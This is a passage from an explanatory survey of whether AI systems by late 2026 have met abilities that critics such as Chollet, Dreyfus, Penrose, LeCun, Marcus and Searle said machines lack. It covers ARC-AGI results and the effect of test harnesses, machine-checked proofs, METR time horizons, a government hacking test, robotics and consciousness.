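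Altman's rule gives a very different result, because each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of intelligence. A factor of two billion is a little over nine tenfold increases. If each added nine points to a model's score, as in the Llama family, the total gain would be between 80 and 90 points, or three to four times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is worthless as a forecast, since it extrapolates across nine factors of ten from models that span one and a half. But it shows how much depends on whether intelligence grows with computing or with its logarithm. Musk and Altman, who founded OpenAI together, use "intelligence" to mean different things.

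Musk and Altman could both be right. The number of copies of a model that can be run grows in proportion to power, so Musk's machine might hold a million times humanity's worth of artificial workers, which Bostrom would call a collective superintelligence. Altman's logarithm concerns how able each copy is. A million humanities would get through far more work than one, but they would not be a mind a million times as intelligent as a person, and signal delays would keep many of them from working together closely.

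A single model big enough to use all that power would also run out of text to train on. If the machine spent a hundred days training one model at the efficiency of Nvidia's card, it would use about 10^15 times Chinchilla's compute. Under Hoffmann's rule, model size and training text each grow as the square root of compute, so the model would need some thirty million times as much text as Chinchilla. Everyone alive, speaking sixteen thousand words a day each, would take more than six hundred years to produce that much. Companies can make up some of the shortage with text written by other models, or with problems whose answers a program can check. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to human writing, so it doesn't cover that kind of training.

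The power would also be hard to collect. A millionth of the Sun's output is about two thousand times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the collectors would have to orbit the Sun. On Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, using that much power would rank a civilisation at about 1.46, compared with humanity's 0.72 in 2015. In an essay summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that predictions of swarms of collectors around the Sun often rest entirely on AI becoming more capable, with no serious study of how hard the swarms would be to build. They want futurists to outline the engineering first, as Sandberg did for Zeus and Uranos. SpaceX has not yet launched the first satellite of its Starmind constellation, and Musk's millionth of the Sun's output would take more than two billion constellations of that size.

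## Abilities said to be beyond machines, tested on current systems

Musk and Altman disagree about how fast machines' abilities grow with computing power, but both expect them to keep growing. Critics since Dreyfus have argued that no amount of computing power would give machines certain human abilities, because computers would still lack whatever people use to notice what matters, handle objects or understand a sentence. Researchers can test some of these claims, and in 2026 the results changed almost every month.

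### Solving unfamiliar problems

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a programmer can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defined intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

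Chollet argued that making language models bigger would not be enough for them to work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, though he never claimed that machines could not do this. He pressed the argument harder as the models grew. To test it, he wrote the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as keeping only the largest shape, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles does not help.

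For several years the results supported him. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024 after far more training. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing per puzzle. The extra computing added only the last twelve points, and the rest of the gain came with the change to a reasoning model, which also computes more per answer than GPT-4o.

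A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, records that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24.03%. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, using open-source AI without an internet connection, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

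ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but is given no rules or goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the games, explains that the player must explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there. Dreyfus had argued that a program cannot tell which facts matter without a rule for doing so, and players of these games are given no such rule.

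ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with a person. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, planned to stop a model after about five times the human number of attempts, so a level finished just inside that limit would still earn about 4%. The best model at launch scored about 0.5% overall, so it hardly finished any levels.

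A low score on ARC-AGI-3 mostly reflects games that the model never understood. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. In principle, a model could also score 7.8%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July, by finishing every level with 3.6 times as many actions as a person.

The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. In September GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This baseline was the median among people who completed a level, from tests on about 500 members of the public. At the launch, The Decoder had described a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize writes in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was "effectively reaching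 human parity on the benchmark", meaning parity with a typical person who finished the level.

### The two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the model the current grid, collects its move and determines what the model remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company. Between moves, it keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the record when it grows too long, a process called compaction.

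Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores that the foundation released in December, which complete the table.

| Model | Score reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | about 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
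| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points higher than at its maximum setting in the Standard harness, and the run cost less. A comparison that spread after its release set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

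ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also lets readers compare companies fairly. But human players remember their thoughts between moves, and nobody counts that as outside help, so the Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions of the human test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet instead rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as companies report them and their cost.

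### Scale or method?

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which anyone can play, depended heavily on how it was run. It scored 13.3% in the official harness. OpenAI got 38.3% by keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 95.35% with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. All three results came from the same model, so the training compute was identical.

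The last figure needs some discounting, because ARC Prize has not verified it, and Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better score. A harness can also be tailored to the games its designers know. In tests with Duke University, a hand-made harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a familiar game but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry whose author warned that the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones. The entry scored best with all of the author's extra machinery switched off.

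The model matters too, since GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% with the same kind of settings that took Sol to 38.3%. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that improvement came from more computing, because the companies seldom publish how much they use for training. Anthropic also did not explain how Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles is plausible, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less, and it scored below its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. If practice on similar games explains part of the ARC-AGI-3 score, Chollet's definition would discount that part.

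Some very small systems also do well on the older puzzles. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, about 1/900 as many as Chinchilla, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which uses hidden puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples, and it scored 13.33% on the published ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either scored alone. Unlike the leading models, these programs can do little except solve such puzzles.

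These results therefore support much of what Chollet claimed. Larger models did not solve his puzzles until companies changed how the models trained and reasoned, and changing the harness then added more than thirty points without any further training. The results do not show that a small general model could have done the same. People also remain far cheaper. Astra's least expensive run cost $17,332, or at least $128 a game even if it covered all 135, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

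ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite goal. That also limits how much the results count against Dreyfus. Astra finds out what matters in a grid of 4,096 cells, whereas the racegoer in Dreyfus's example had to notice an allergy or a quarrel among all the facts in the world. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

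### New mathematics

Penrose attributed mathematical insight to a physical process that no computer can simulate, so on his theory computers should fall short of mathematicians somewhere. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains it with two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. The permanent is calculated like the determinant but without the minus signs, yet mathematicians know a fast method only for the determinant. A proof would show that no fast method exists for the permanent.

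Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers. These checks are strong evidence that the steps follow from one another. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what Valiant meant, and Root.cz found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

If the proofs hold, they weaken Penrose's argument, though he could still expect computers to fail on some other problem. They do not affect Lucas's argument, because a proof in Lean is a derivation in a formal system, and he always accepted that machines could produce those. His claim concerns the one formula that each system cannot prove.

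### Reliability and judgement in long work

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time rather than the model's running time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a 50% horizon of 214 minutes.

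Someone who cannot check a model's results needs it to succeed more than half the time, so METR also estimates an 80% horizon. In December 2025 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, but a longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes.

By May 2026, METR could no longer measure the leading models precisely. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable figures beyond 16 hours. In March it had found that an assumption in its statistics had raised recent figures by up to 20%. The trend is steeply upwards.

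A hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute involved longer runs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building a simulated company network, without planting a route for attackers to find, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, with a median run of about fifteen hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of twelve straight successes, so the result does not prove perfect reliability, but it is strong evidence against the view that such systems always go off track in long tasks.

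The quality of research is much harder to judge than the success of a hacking attempt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. The test covered only two papers, and the judges had answered the same questions themselves, which made them unusually well informed but perhaps also attached to their own approach. Newer models have since overtaken both, and nobody knows whether they would do better.

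In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to work on. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's figures show that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to step in. This excludes failed tasks, so the agents finished an even smaller share of all tasks of that length without help.

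### Bodies and children

Dreyfus thought that people understand the world through bodies with needs and skills, and Moravec expected hand-eye coordination to be among the last human abilities that computers would match. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that machines are getting better at it. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes robots that solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture under the model's control. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot and camera images, the company says Fable 5.2 beat the other leading models and most systems built specifically for robots.

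These are the company's own claims, and a video of successes does not show how many attempts failed. Some specialised systems also remained ahead on RoboDojo. Still, a general model that beats most specialised systems is hard to reconcile with the idea that bodily skill needs a human body. Alex Albert of Anthropic commented that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too", a reference to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject.

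Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, compares machines with children. He says a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without practising, and a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in about twenty hours. By the end of 2025, after years of development, cars from the driverless taxi company Waymo had covered more than a hundred million miles without a human driver. They largely match human driving but did not learn it as quickly as a teenager does, and Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns learning.

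Children also learn to talk from far fewer words than large language models are trained on. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most a hundred million words, roughly what a child hears in its first decade. Chinchilla was trained on more than ten thousand times as much text. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the winning entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. But the contest mostly tested grammar and simple language tasks, and its small models could not hold a conversation as a ten-year-old can.

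The comparison changes if visual input counts as data. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 10^15 bytes through the optic nerves, about fifty times the amount of text used to train the largest language models. If he is right, children learn from a great deal of data, most of which is not language.

Defenders of language models reply that pre-training gives a model the head start that evolution gave children. But the human genome can hold at most about 800 megabytes, less than 1% of what it takes to store a model with 70 billion parameters. Evolution may have passed on a good way of learning, but it cannot have passed on much detailed knowledge. Trained models can also learn quickly, and Astra masters a new game in fewer actions than a typical adult. However, no company has shown a model that becomes generally capable from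 as few words as a child encounters.

### LeCun, Marcus and their critics

According to the French magazine *Alliancy*, LeCun still held in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. A language model chooses the next token from a fixed list. No list could contain every possible next moment of a video, and a model that tried to predict each leaf on a tree would waste most of its computation. He proposes "world models", which predict only an abstract summary of what will happen next and use it to plan.

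He has also argued that small mistakes accumulate until a long answer goes off course. This part of his case has failed, because reasoning models now regularly reach correct answers after writing thousands of tokens, by detecting mistakes and going back to fix them.

The argument about world models is harder to judge. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games record where things are and what each control does, which amounts to a small model of each game. In a separate test where ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote programs that predicted the guards' patrols in a maze and compared the predictions with what happened. LeCun can answer that a grid of coloured cells is the sort of world that tokens can represent. A robot working from camera images is a better test of his view, and Fable 5.2's results on RoboDojo will count against that view if independent testers confirm them.

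Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, has long argued that bigger neural networks will not become reliable reasoners unless they are combined with explicit symbols and rules. In September he rejected the claim that Astra is a general intelligence, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported. The ARC-AGI results give him some support, since Zeng and colleagues' harness works by writing rules as programs, and Astra invented an algebraic shorthand for its notes. But Astra produced the shorthand by itself, and its designers did not have to build in a separate system for handling symbols. The results support Marcus if he means that good reasoning uses symbols, but count against him if he means that engineers must add them.

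In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things: follow the story of a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, or turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check. Marcus would lose if AI managed three of them. The companies' Lean proofs suggest that AI is close to the last, but those started from the companies' own proofs, while the bet covers any proof in the literature. Cooking looks furthest away, because it takes much more than unscrewing a bottle cap.

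### Understanding and feeling

No score could settle Searle's argument, because his room already answers perfectly. A harder test would only need a longer rule book.

Stapledon's Great Brains had no feeling for love or art, and did not gain it through thousands of years of successful research. A language model can write movingly about love because it has learned from the words of millions of people who felt it, so it would probably write much the same whether or not it felt anything. An examiner can test whether a machine predicts what people value and whether it acts to protect those things. Passing either test would not show that the machine cares about them, since a con artist can predict what people value and a hired guard can protect it while caring only about his wages.

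How a system works may be better evidence of consciousness than its test scores. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues collected features that scientific theories link to consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that shares information among specialised parts, and looked for them in the design of AI systems. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. A single feature is weak evidence, since Case and Danger's puzzle-solver uses ideas from workspace theory but needs thirty seconds of one processor's time per puzzle and is unlikely to have feelings. The method also assumes that the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness, which Searle denies.

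| Capacity | Who claimed that machines lack it | Result by the end of 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to solve unfamiliar problems | Chollet, of language models that only get bigger | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter harness; at best 81.2% in the Standard one | Partly met |
| A sense of what matters | Dreyfus | Models find the goals of simple games; the original authors rejected both agent-run studies | Partly met |
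| Mathematical insight | Penrose | Machine-checked proofs of a conjecture from 1979, with no documented full review by mathematicians | Partly met |
| Seeing that one's own Gödel formula is true | Lucas | None | Not testable by performance |
| Reliability in long work | Marcus | Twelve successes out of twelve in a fifteen-hour hacking test; frequent human help in research | Partly met |
| Bodily skill | Dreyfus, LeCun | Good results with a simulated robot, reported by the company | Partly met |
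| Learning language from as few words as a child | LeCun | Small models learn grammar; generally capable ones need thousands of times more text | Not met |
| Compassion and wisdom | Weizenbaum | None | Not testable by performance |
| Understanding | Searle | None | Not testable by performance |
| Insight into values | Stapledon | None | Not testable by performance |
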